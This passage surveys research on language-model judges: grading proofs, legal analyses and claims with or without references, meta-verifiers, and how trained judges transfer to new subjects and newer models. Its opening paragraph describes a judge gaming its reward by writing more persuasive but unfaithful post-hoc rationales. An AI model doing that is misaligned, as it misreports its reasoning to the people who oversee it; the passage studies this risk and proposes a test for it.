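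A judge rewarded for good explanations could also earn a higher reward by writing more persuasive rationales without changing how it reaches its verdicts. This risk arises because, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, a grader that sees only the text cannot distinguish the reasoning behind an answer from a justification written afterwards.

Researchers could directly test whether training on rationales makes a model's explanations more faithful. They would train two copies of the same model on the same evidence and verdicts, but include rationales for only one. Both copies would then judge new claims with and without a misleading label, and write reasons when asked. Researchers would count how often each copy mentioned the label when it had changed the verdict. If the copy trained on rationales mentioned the label no more often than the other,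 its training would have taught it to write explanations without making them more faithful.

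## Whether a judge can grade reasoning it could not produce

A judge can check a claim about the water plant against the official notice, but when it grades a proof or a financial calculation, it often has only the question and the argument. It then has to work out for itself whether each step holds, and it will probably miss a mistake that it would have made too.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for 0 raised to an enormous power. The proposed solution answers 1, citing the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The rule is true but doesn't apply, because 0 is the base here and not the exponent, and the correct answer is 0. A judge that confuses the two expressions will approve the solution.

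Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 may take many attempts, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 works. A judge can also reject a proof by finding a single false step, without knowing a correct proof. Researchers disagree about how much easier checking is when an argument is long and its errors are subtle.

### Questions the judge gets wrong

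In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's ability to grade answers to a question depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six language models answered all 200, and people marked the answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

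In one test, each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair in which only one was correct. The table shows how closely four of the judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
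| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with people much less on questions it had answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly. GPT-4o did even worse when it used its own wrong answer as the reference, in line with the analysis by Dorner and colleagues.

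This does not prove that a judge grades badly because it cannot solve the problem, since the questions a model fails tend to be harder, and answers to harder questions may be more difficult for any judge to grade. But giving GPT-4o a correct reference answer raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same questions, so most of its difficulty in grading came from lacking the right answer.

Whether the reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. A developer can therefore let a model draft the references, but someone has to check them. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions,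 and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those references were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

### Finding the first wrong step

*JudgeBench*, an earlier benchmark, tests whether judges can tell which of two answers is objectively correct in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A judge could pass such a test by solving each problem itself and checking which final answer matches its own, without following the reasoning in either answer.

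ProcessBench, another early benchmark, tests the reasoning more directly. The judge reads a step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem and must find the first wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), the score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves every solution scores 0.

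Fan and colleagues report scores for several judges. The first two columns cover the easiest and hardest of the benchmark's four sets of problems.

| Judge | School word problems | Olympiad-level problems | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
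| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Four of the five judges did worse on the olympiad-level problems. This would be expected if grading a problem depends on being able to solve it, but the errors in those solutions may also be subtler. The best judge was o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, so a newer general-purpose model is not automatically a better judge.

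Fan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on only 3,200 solutions, and they never told it which steps were wrong. It received a reward of 1 if it correctly judged whether the whole solution was right, and 0 otherwise. To explain why it nevertheless learned to check steps, they derive a lower bound on the information about the steps, *I*, that the judge's reasoning must contain:

*I* ≥ *H*₁ − *H*₂ − *H*₃

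Here *H*₁ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge reasons, *H*₂ is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate, and *H*₃ is the uncertainty that would remain if someone revealed which steps were correct. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss (1 bit), the judge ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the steps fully determine the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

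When the steps only loosely determine the outcome, *H*₃ is large and the bound guarantees little. This may be why the same method worked less well on records of AI agents' work, where it helped the model identify 49.1% of first errors, up from 43.7%.

Newer benchmarks make the task harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses frontier models' solutions to recent olympiad problems and counts every step that follows from a mistake as wrong. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% at classifying the steps of 100 artificial arguments as valid or invalid, but located the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of them.

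### Proofs with and without a reference solution

Proofs are a more demanding test because many have no final answer to compare. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts scored 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. Six judges then scored proofs using different materials. The table shows the average distance between their scores and the experts'.

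| Judge | No materials | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without materials, every judge was too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. A marking scheme narrowed the gap between the best and worst judges from 1.3 points to 0.8, so both the judge's ability and its materials mattered. Some of the scheme's benefit may come from giving the judges the same rules for partial credit that the experts had used.

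More recent models still make mistakes without a reference. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on competition proofs and found balanced accuracy ranging from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found that judges commonly passed flawed proofs in two ways. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it. At other times, it supplied a missing argument itself and didn't notice that the writer had left it out. Skill at solving problems could make this second mistake more likely, since a judge can only make it if it can fill the gap.

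Some of these failures came from how the judge read the proof. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs, and 12 prompts together exposed at least 135 of them. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial, which used the model's habit of filling gaps to detect errors. The model could evidently find most of the errors. But the researchers had tuned the prompts on these same proofs, and the prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct ones.

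Using a second set of prompts and accepting a proof only if at least 8 of 12 readings approved it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

A reference solution may make up for a weaker judge more cheaply. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution for each of 200 olympiad proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 87.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. The differences between the three models could be due to chance, but GPT-OSS cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. A judge that marked every proof as a fail would have agreed with the human decision on 71.5%.

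Grayzel contrasts this with the gap that Naik and colleagues found, and suggests that a reference leaves the judge with less to work out for itself. The studies differ in their models, proofs and pass marks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even with a reference, the judges were not safe to rely on. In Grayzel's study, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap judges had all passed.

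A judge's ability can still matter when it has detailed guidance. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same proofs with the same rubrics. The older model gave scores that were 0.34 points higher on average on a seven-point scale, and the newer model agreed better with human grades.

A reference can also make a judge too strict, as reference summaries did in the tests on news. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model sometimes marked students down because their approach differed from the instructor's. The model agreed with graduate teaching assistants on 67% of the grades for solution quality, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87%.

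### Separating ability from the missing reference

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) conclude in *QEDBENCH*, a study of university-level proofs, that skill at solving problems does not guarantee reliable grading. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. However, only one of the seven judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro, was also among the five models that wrote the proofs, so the study cannot compare most judges' grading with their own solutions.

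A better test would use two judges, A and B, and two sets of problems, one that only A can solve and one that only B can solve. Both judges would grade the same correct and flawed solutions without reference answers. If each judge graded better on the problems it could solve, problem difficulty could not explain the result, because each set is hard for one judge and easy for the other.

The researchers would then repeat the test with correct references. If the gap disappeared, the judges had lacked only the answer, but if it remained, they could not follow the argument well enough even when given the answer. Judges would also have to identify the faulty step, and some correct solutions should use a different approach from the reference. Otherwise a judge could do well by rejecting any unfamiliar solution. Krumdick and colleagues already have much of the data for the first half, since their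 five judges answered and graded the same questions.

### Checking the faults that a grader reports

Open problems have no reference solution, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader to work without one:

1. Experts score a collection of proofs. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
2. The grader reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the score. If the expert's score is *s* and the grader's is *s′*, the reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.
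3. Experts rate the grader's reports according to whether the faults exist and justify the score.
4. A second model, the meta-verifier, learns to give these ratings.
5. The grader continues training, but its reward for the score is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its report.

The meta-verifier corrects a flaw in the second step, which could reward a grader for giving the right score even if it invented a fault. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5, and the grader gives it 0.5 but criticizes a sound step. The first reward would be 1, but if the meta-verifier rates the report 0, the combined reward is also 0. EASE's reasoning judge had no such check when it rejected a sound passage about hurricanes as inconsistent.

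After this training, the average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The second signal seems to have improved the grader's reasons, but the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so the grader may partly have learned what the meta-verifier accepts. New ratings from experts would be stronger evidence.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and they relied on this difference to label new proofs automatically. The grader reads each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every report of a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs are sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure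 replaced human labelling completely.

Repeated reading helps when a judge can find an error but often misses it. If a judge has a 20% chance of finding a flaw in one reading, it has an 83% chance of finding it at least once in eight independent readings (1 − 0.8⁸). But more readings will not help if the judge shares the writer's misconception and never detects the flaw.

The grader then supplied the rewards for training a model to write proofs. With extensive checking and revision, that model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Experts marked the final proofs, so these results are good evidence that the grader was useful in training, but they do not show how often the grader would misjudge another model's proof.

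Shao and colleagues also found that a model may miss errors for reasons other than a lack of ability. When the proof writer had to write and evaluate a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore also rewarded the writer for assessing its own proofs accurately.

### Formal proofs and legal arguments

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle can replace the judge when people or models can write a statement and its proof in a formal language. It checks every step mechanically, so it does not matter whether a language model could have found or followed the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

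Legal reasoning has no equivalent check. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse cases on freedom of expression from the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to decide, in four steps, whether the state interfered with the right and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the analyses of 22 cases with the Court's own reasoning and rated how thoroughly each covered the four steps. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also rated the analyses, following the same protocol.

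The researchers measured agreement on thoroughness with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the models but only 0.09 among the students. Each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). As with the two models that shared a standard at TREC, the models' agreement with each other did not mean that they agreed with people.

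The students' low alpha exaggerates their disagreement. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but they gave most analyses high ratings, and alpha tends to be low when ratings vary so little. This narrow range also limits how strongly any judge's ratings could correlate with theirs. The models did not agree with each other on everything either, with an alpha of 0.08 for conciseness.

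Overall, the models rated thoroughness slightly lower than the students did, but Raina and colleagues report that the models overrated the hardest step, necessity, which requires weighing the restriction against its purpose. In one case, Turkish prison authorities had withheld photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analyses missed this practical point. An analysis can apply the right legal test step by step and still miss the consideration that decides the case, and a judge that looks mainly for the expected structure would not notice the omission.

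Checking whether an analysis predicted the Court's verdict cannot replace grading its reasoning. Analyses that predicted the verdict correctly were rated almost the same as those that did not (4.27 and 4.20 out of 5). The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting one would have been about as accurate as GPT-5.4. Rewarding a judge model for correct outcomes, as Fan and colleagues did in mathematics, would therefore teach it little about legal reasoning.

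A second legal study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), also found that model grades were a poor replacement for human ones. Another model's grades for answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from human assessments.

### A general-purpose grader

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a prompted model can grade work in many fields without further training if developers make better use of its uncertainty. An ordinary judge reports only its most probable score. Suppose it gives each of two attempts a 60% chance of deserving 15 out of 20, with the remaining 40% on 16 for the first and 13 for the second. Both would receive 15. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 15.4 and 14.2 and breaks the tie.

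In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked pairs of attempts at computer tasks, one successful and one failed. Using 20 score levels instead of one raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Sixteen repeated evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three grading criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone.

One pair of attempts shows how a judge can assess work it could not do. Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, Claude waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed attempt, it never compared them on the real database. Gemini could prefer the successful attempt by looking at how Claude had tested its work, even if Gemini could not have written the faster query.

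Kwok and colleagues also used the method to choose the best of several attempts at software and medical tasks, and to compare recordings of robots. The results were strong in all three fields, which supports the claim that one grading method can work across subjects. But better use of a judge's probabilities cannot supply knowledge that the judge lacks, and on the computer tasks the judge still put about one pair of attempts in five in the wrong order. The researchers could measure these mistakes because automatic tests had already shown which attempts succeeded. In law, experts would first have to agree on which argument was better.

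## How well trained judges transfer to new domains and newer models

Developers can adapt a prompted grader, like the one Kwok and colleagues built, to a new field by giving it new instructions. A trained judge relies on what it learned from its training examples, which may be quite different from the new material. Developers usually measure its accuracy on a test set made in the same way as its training data, so that accuracy may not hold for the material they want it to judge.

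Four things can change between training and use:

| What changes | Example for a judge trained on claims about water plants |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | The claims are about vaccine trials |
| Questions | The claims are about water plants that were not in the training data |
| Source of the text | A newer language model wrote the text, and its mistakes are harder to spot |
| Grading task | The judge has to score evidence from 1 to 5 instead of choosing "sufficient" or "insufficient" |

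Many experiments change several of these at once, which makes a drop in accuracy hard to explain.

### EASE on recent news

Wei and colleagues built RealTimeNews-25 to test EASE on recent events. It contains 3,487 items from June 2024 to September 2025, of which 1,963 are real reports from outlets such as NBC and the BBC. The other 1,524 are false items that a language model made by changing names, places, dates or other details in real articles. For example, a report that Germany's president would formally dismiss Chancellor Scholz on March 25 became a report that France's president would dismiss a Prime Minister Dupont on April 15. People checked each false item against the original. EASE could not use the original source in its search.

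Wei and colleagues found no reliable evidence for 37 of 100 sampled items, compared with 15 to 21 in the older collections. The sample is small, so the true share could be between about 28% and 47%.

| System | Accuracy on RealTimeNews-25 |
|---|---|
| MIMoE-FND, which uses no outside evidence | 0.501 |
| EASE's tone classifier alone | 0.535 |
| Always answering "real" | 0.563 |
| EASE's reasoning classifier alone | 0.576 |
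| EASE's evidence classifier alone | 0.607 |
| EASE with untrained judges | 0.669 |
| DEFAME, a fact-checking system | 0.698 |
| EASE with trained judges | 0.756 |

Recent news was much harder for EASE than the older news, on which it scored between 0.90 and 0.96. Training the judges still removed 26% of the errors on recent news, about the same share as on GossipCop.

The judges also helped more on RealTimeNews-25 than on the older news. Untrained judges added almost nothing to the best single classifier on the older news, but they added six percentage points on RealTimeNews-25, and trained judges added 15. One likely reason is that many of the false items are professional reports with a few facts changed, so their tone reveals little about whether they are true. EASE therefore gains more from judging when to rely on the evidence.

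Wei and colleagues present these results as generalisation to new events, but they do not say which data trained the judges for this test. Six of the seven rival news classifiers scored below 0.563, which would be odd if they had trained on RealTimeNews-25, since they should at least have learned that most items are real. That suggests the systems had trained on older news. But the human check of ChatGPT's evidence labels included 100 pairs from RealTimeNews-25, so ChatGPT had labelled evidence from that collection, and the judges could have learned from those labels. Wei and colleagues' code repository, which now calls the collection EmergingNews-25, does not settle the question. The gain from training may therefore reflect transfer to new events or ordinary learning from similar items.

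The comparison with fact-checking systems depends on a scoring choice. Three of these systems answered "not enough information" for between 33% and 50% of the items, and Wei and colleagues counted every such answer as "fake". This scoring counts a reasonable answer as an error when a report is real but has no reliable evidence.

DEFAME's results show this effect. If the test had the same mix of real and false items as the whole collection, the published scores imply that DEFAME caught about 93% of the false items but accepted only 52% of the real ones. EASE caught about 75% and accepted 76%. On the same assumption, balanced accuracy is about 0.72 for DEFAME and 0.76 for EASE, a gap roughly half as large as the one in ordinary accuracy. A fairer comparison would report how many items each system answered and how often those answers were right.

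### Answers from newer models

A judge can go out of date even if its subject stays the same, because the models whose answers it grades keep improving. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with nine open models that answered competition mathematics problems. The four older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems in a single attempt, and the five newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

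Singh and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem from each model, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The judge had to pick the correct answer. Because both answers came from one model, the judge could not succeed by recognising the writing style of a better model.

They trained three models as judges, each on 70,000 pairs from either the older or the newer models. GPT-4o wrote several judgements of each pair, and they used the known solutions to identify the right ones. The first training method taught the judge to imitate the right judgements. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), made right judgements more probable relative to wrong ones. The third combined the two.

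The table gives results for the combined method on problems that were not in the training data. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | Untrained: older answers | Untrained: newer answers | Trained on older: older answers | Trained on older: newer answers | Trained on newer: older answers | Trained on newer: newer answers |
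|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Singh and colleagues define a measure of how well a judge copes with newer models:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

J_weak is the judge trained on answers from the older, weaker models, and the label on Acc shows whose answers the judge is grading. For Mistral 24B, the measure is 65.2 − 71.4, or −6.2 percentage points. Across all judges and training methods, it ranged from −0.9 to −6.2 on mathematics and from −0.1 to −1.8 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects including law and psychology.

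Old training data did less harm than these figures suggest. Untrained judges also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points on mathematics, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. In the table, the two smaller judges lost about as much after training as before it. Only Mistral 24B clearly lost more after training, 6.2 points compared with 2.7 before.

A more informative test compares two judges on the same newer answers, one trained on older answers and the other on newer ones. On mathematics, the judge trained on newer answers did better by 0.3 to 2.0 points when training used imitation alone, and by 4.0 to 7.6 points when it included DPO. Each test had about 2,500 pairs, so gains of a point or two could be chance, but the larger ones are probably real.

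On answers from older models, judges trained on newer models' answers did about as well as judges trained on the older ones, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A developer can therefore usually keep one up-to-date judge instead of a separate judge for each generation of models.

Singh and colleagues also took a judge trained with DPO on older answers and gave it a shorter round of training on newer ones. They conclude that this adapts the judge to both kinds of answer in a more balanced way. However, Mistral 24B's score on newer answers to new problems rose only from 65.4% to 66.1%, while training from scratch on newer answers reached 69.7%. Its FutureProof score improved from −3.2 to about −0.8, mainly because the judge became worse at judging older answers. FutureProof is a difference between two accuracies and can improve when one of them falls, so both accuracies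 need reporting too.

The study's newer group includes a model with 70 billion parameters, while all the older models have fewer than 10 billion, so the study cannot separate the effect of age from that of size. All nine models are also much weaker than current ones. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a judge trained on their answers would lose more than six points on a current model's answers or whether the loss would level off.

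### New questions

For some judges, unfamiliar questions did more harm than unfamiliar models. Singh and colleagues compared two tests with fresh answers from the models used in training. One test reused problems from the judge's training data, and the other used new problems. These are the results for the judges trained on newer answers with the combined method:

| Judge | New answers to training problems | New answers to new problems |
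|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 67.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 81.3% | 71.1% |

Untrained judges' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so the new problems were not much harder. The trained judges had probably learned the solutions to some of the training problems and could then pick the answer that matched. The score of Mistral 24B, the largest judge, fell the most, perhaps because it could memorise more.

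On new problems, Mistral 24B scored 71.1% after training, compared with 38.0% before, which suggests that training taught it more than memorised solutions. Testing it on the training problems would have overstated its accuracy by ten points.

A judge of evidence could also memorize facts from its training data. If the training data often repeats the claim that a water plant reopened on Monday, always with the label "true", the judge might learn that fact and ignore the documents. Testing it on new documents about the same plant would not reveal this, so a developer should test it on claims that are absent from the training data, not just on new documents.

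### A new grading task

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested how trained judges perform when the grading task changes. They ran each of four judges, including JudgeLM, on the tests that the other judges' developers had designed. Some of the judges had learned to compare two answers, while Prometheus had learned to score one answer at a time.

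| Judge | Training task | Comparing two answers, accuracy on JudgeLM's test | Scoring one answer, correlation on Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Score two answers together | 82.4% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | Pick the better answer | 66.4% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | Both kinds of task | 77.8% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | Score one answer | 24.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | None, prompted only | 84.2% | 0.74 |

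JudgeLM and Prometheus nearly matched or beat GPT-4 on their own tests but fell far behind it on each other's. When Prometheus scored the two answers separately and Huang and colleagues compared the scores, its result rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. Much of its failure therefore came from the format, though Prometheus was still well behind. Auto-J, which was trained both to compare answers and to score them individually, had the most even results among the trained judges.

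GPT-4 wrote the reference labels for both tests, which may have favoured GPT-4 and the judges trained on its labels. But the trained judges also did worse on MT-Bench, where people wrote the labels, scoring 49% to 55% compared with 67% for GPT-4. MT-Bench required them to grade conversations with several turns, although they had trained on single exchanges.

The trained judges had largely lost the ability to adapt to new instructions. On questions about whether an answer was factual, Auto-J scored 58.3% with instructions written for that task and 59.6% with its original, general ones. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept using the output format they had learned.

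Some of the judges' success also seems to have depended on surface features. When given a correct answer and a wrong but more polished one, the four judges chose the correct answer only 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and the test set. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

Huang and colleagues argue that training turned general-purpose models into classifiers for one task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that cannot write text, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM. The argument is weaker for Auto-J, which scored 53.6% on its own test, compared with 31.7% for DeBERTa.

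These judges were built on models from 2023, and GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the exact gaps are now mainly of historical interest. But the pattern has since recurred in *HALU-J*, whose judge beat GPT-4o on its developers' own test but lost to it on an outside benchmark. When a trained judge beats a prompted model on a test from the judge's own developers, that is therefore weak evidence that it will win elsewhere.

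### New subject matter

The evidence is more encouraging when only the subject changes and the task stays the same. In that case, a developer can prepare the judge by training it on many subjects. Zhao and Flanigan (2025), in *SYNTHVERIFY*, did this without collecting any documents. GPT-4o mini wrote all the training examples in three stages:

1. It lists subjects in which people need to check claims, with a note on what makes each one difficult. A program removes near-duplicates.
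2. For each subject, it plans a short document and then writes it.
3. It writes claims that the document supports, then alters them to produce refuted claims and claims with too little evidence.

Small open models then learned to label the claims based on the documents. Zhao and Flanigan tested them on eight existing datasets of claims, and Llama 3 8B's average balanced accuracy rose from 39.8% to 59.9%.

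This gain of 20.1 points looks larger than it is, because the untrained Llama 3 8B scored at or very near chance on every dataset. A model that always gave the same label would average 39.6%, since five of the datasets have three labels and three have two. Training may first have taught Llama 3 8B to use all the labels.

Gemma 2 2B, an untrained model a quarter of Llama's size, is a more useful comparison. It averaged 55.9% with the same prompt. The four datasets on specialised subjects show how little Llama sometimes gained over it:

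| Dataset | Chance | Llama 3 8B, untrained | Llama 3 8B, trained | Gemma 2 2B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| SciFact (science) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.7% | 52.9% |
| PubHealth (public health) | 33.3% | 33.7% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 50.0% | 50.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% |

Other models started higher and still improved. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 50.9% to 59.0% on average, and InternLM2.5 7B from 49.6% to 62.8%. These gains are better evidence that the training taught the models something about judging claims.

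A more direct test of transfer is to train the same model on different data. Llama 3 8B scored 43.8% on the science claims in SciFact after training only on FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, and 58.6% after training on FEVER plus the generated examples. Adding those examples also raised its score from 40.3% to 50.4% on Climate-FEVER and from 61.0% to 67.0% on CovidFact. Training on Wikipedia claims therefore helped with other subjects, but adding examples on many subjects helped more.

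Zhao and Flanigan attribute the success to examples that reflect the knowledge and difficulties of each subject. Their own tests only partly support this. When they replaced the detailed subject descriptions with simple names such as "climate science", InternLM's score did not change on SciFact and fell by only 0.3 points on VitaminC, another Wikipedia dataset. Removing the plan for each document lowered the two scores more, by 5.2 and 3.3 points. When GPT-4o mini wrote claims and evidence in a single step, the trained model scored only 34.8% on SciFact, below its score without training. Constructing the documents and claims carefully seems to have mattered more than describing the subjects in detail.

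The labels for insufficient evidence are also questionable. GPT-4o mini created these examples by replacing specific details in claims with vaguer wording, such as changing "a 70% reduction in hospitalization rates" to "a significant reduction". But a document that reports a 70% reduction would normally support the vaguer claim too. A judge trained on such examples could learn to associate vague claims with insufficient evidence. When three researchers labelled 50 of the examples, the automatic labels matched the majority about 80% of the time, a rate similar to that for the labels used to train MiniCheck.

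MiniCheck is a stronger case of transfer to new subjects, since its small models did about as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the varied claims in LLM-AggreFact. But the task was still the one they were trained for, deciding whether a document supports a claim.

### A few labels from the new domain

A developer who can label a few items from the new domain can use those labels alongside what a judge has already learned elsewhere. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to combine the two in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*. Their detectors predict whether a language model's answer is wrong from the model's internal activations, without reading evidence, so the results only suggest what might work for judges.

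Li and colleagues trained one detector for each of several familiar domains and another on the few labelled questions from the new one. The final score for an answer is a weighted sum:

score = *b* + *w*₁*ψ*₁ + *w*₂*ψ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*ψ*ₙ

Each *ψ* is one detector's score, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If two detectors have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 1 and −0.5, respectively, their combined score is 0.4 before adding *b*.

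The weights come from the labelled questions in the new domain. A detector trained on those questions would look better than it is, so Li and colleagues split the questions into three groups and scored each group with a detector trained on the other two. This lets the method rely on older detectors only when they predict the new answers well.

The experiments used six question-answering datasets, treating each in turn as the new domain. With 25 labelled questions, the combination raised the average AUC for detecting wrong answers by 6.8% compared with a detector trained only on those questions. For detecting wrong steps in mathematical reasoning, it raised AUC by 8.4%. The benefit shrank with more labels. With 50 questions, AUC for wrong answers rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

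Li and colleagues got 375 answers from 25 labelled questions by writing two paraphrases of each question and sampling five answers to each of the three versions. A program labelled these answers by comparing them with reference answers. For a judge of evidence, a developer would have to label each claim and its set of documents by hand or trust another judge to do it.

Combining domains added only 1.6 points on average when Li and colleagues used a different detector, based on the model's attention patterns. The method would still be easy to try with judges. A developer moving to medical claims could combine the scores of judges trained on climate, science and Wikipedia claims, using a small medical sample to choose the weights. If the sample were large enough, the developer could also use it to check whether the judges' error rates had changed.

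A teacher model can label new material when people cannot. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this on models that write text, not on judges. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to summarise Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. A language model preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 36% of cases. This rose to 83% after Llama was trained on news summaries written by a larger teacher model.

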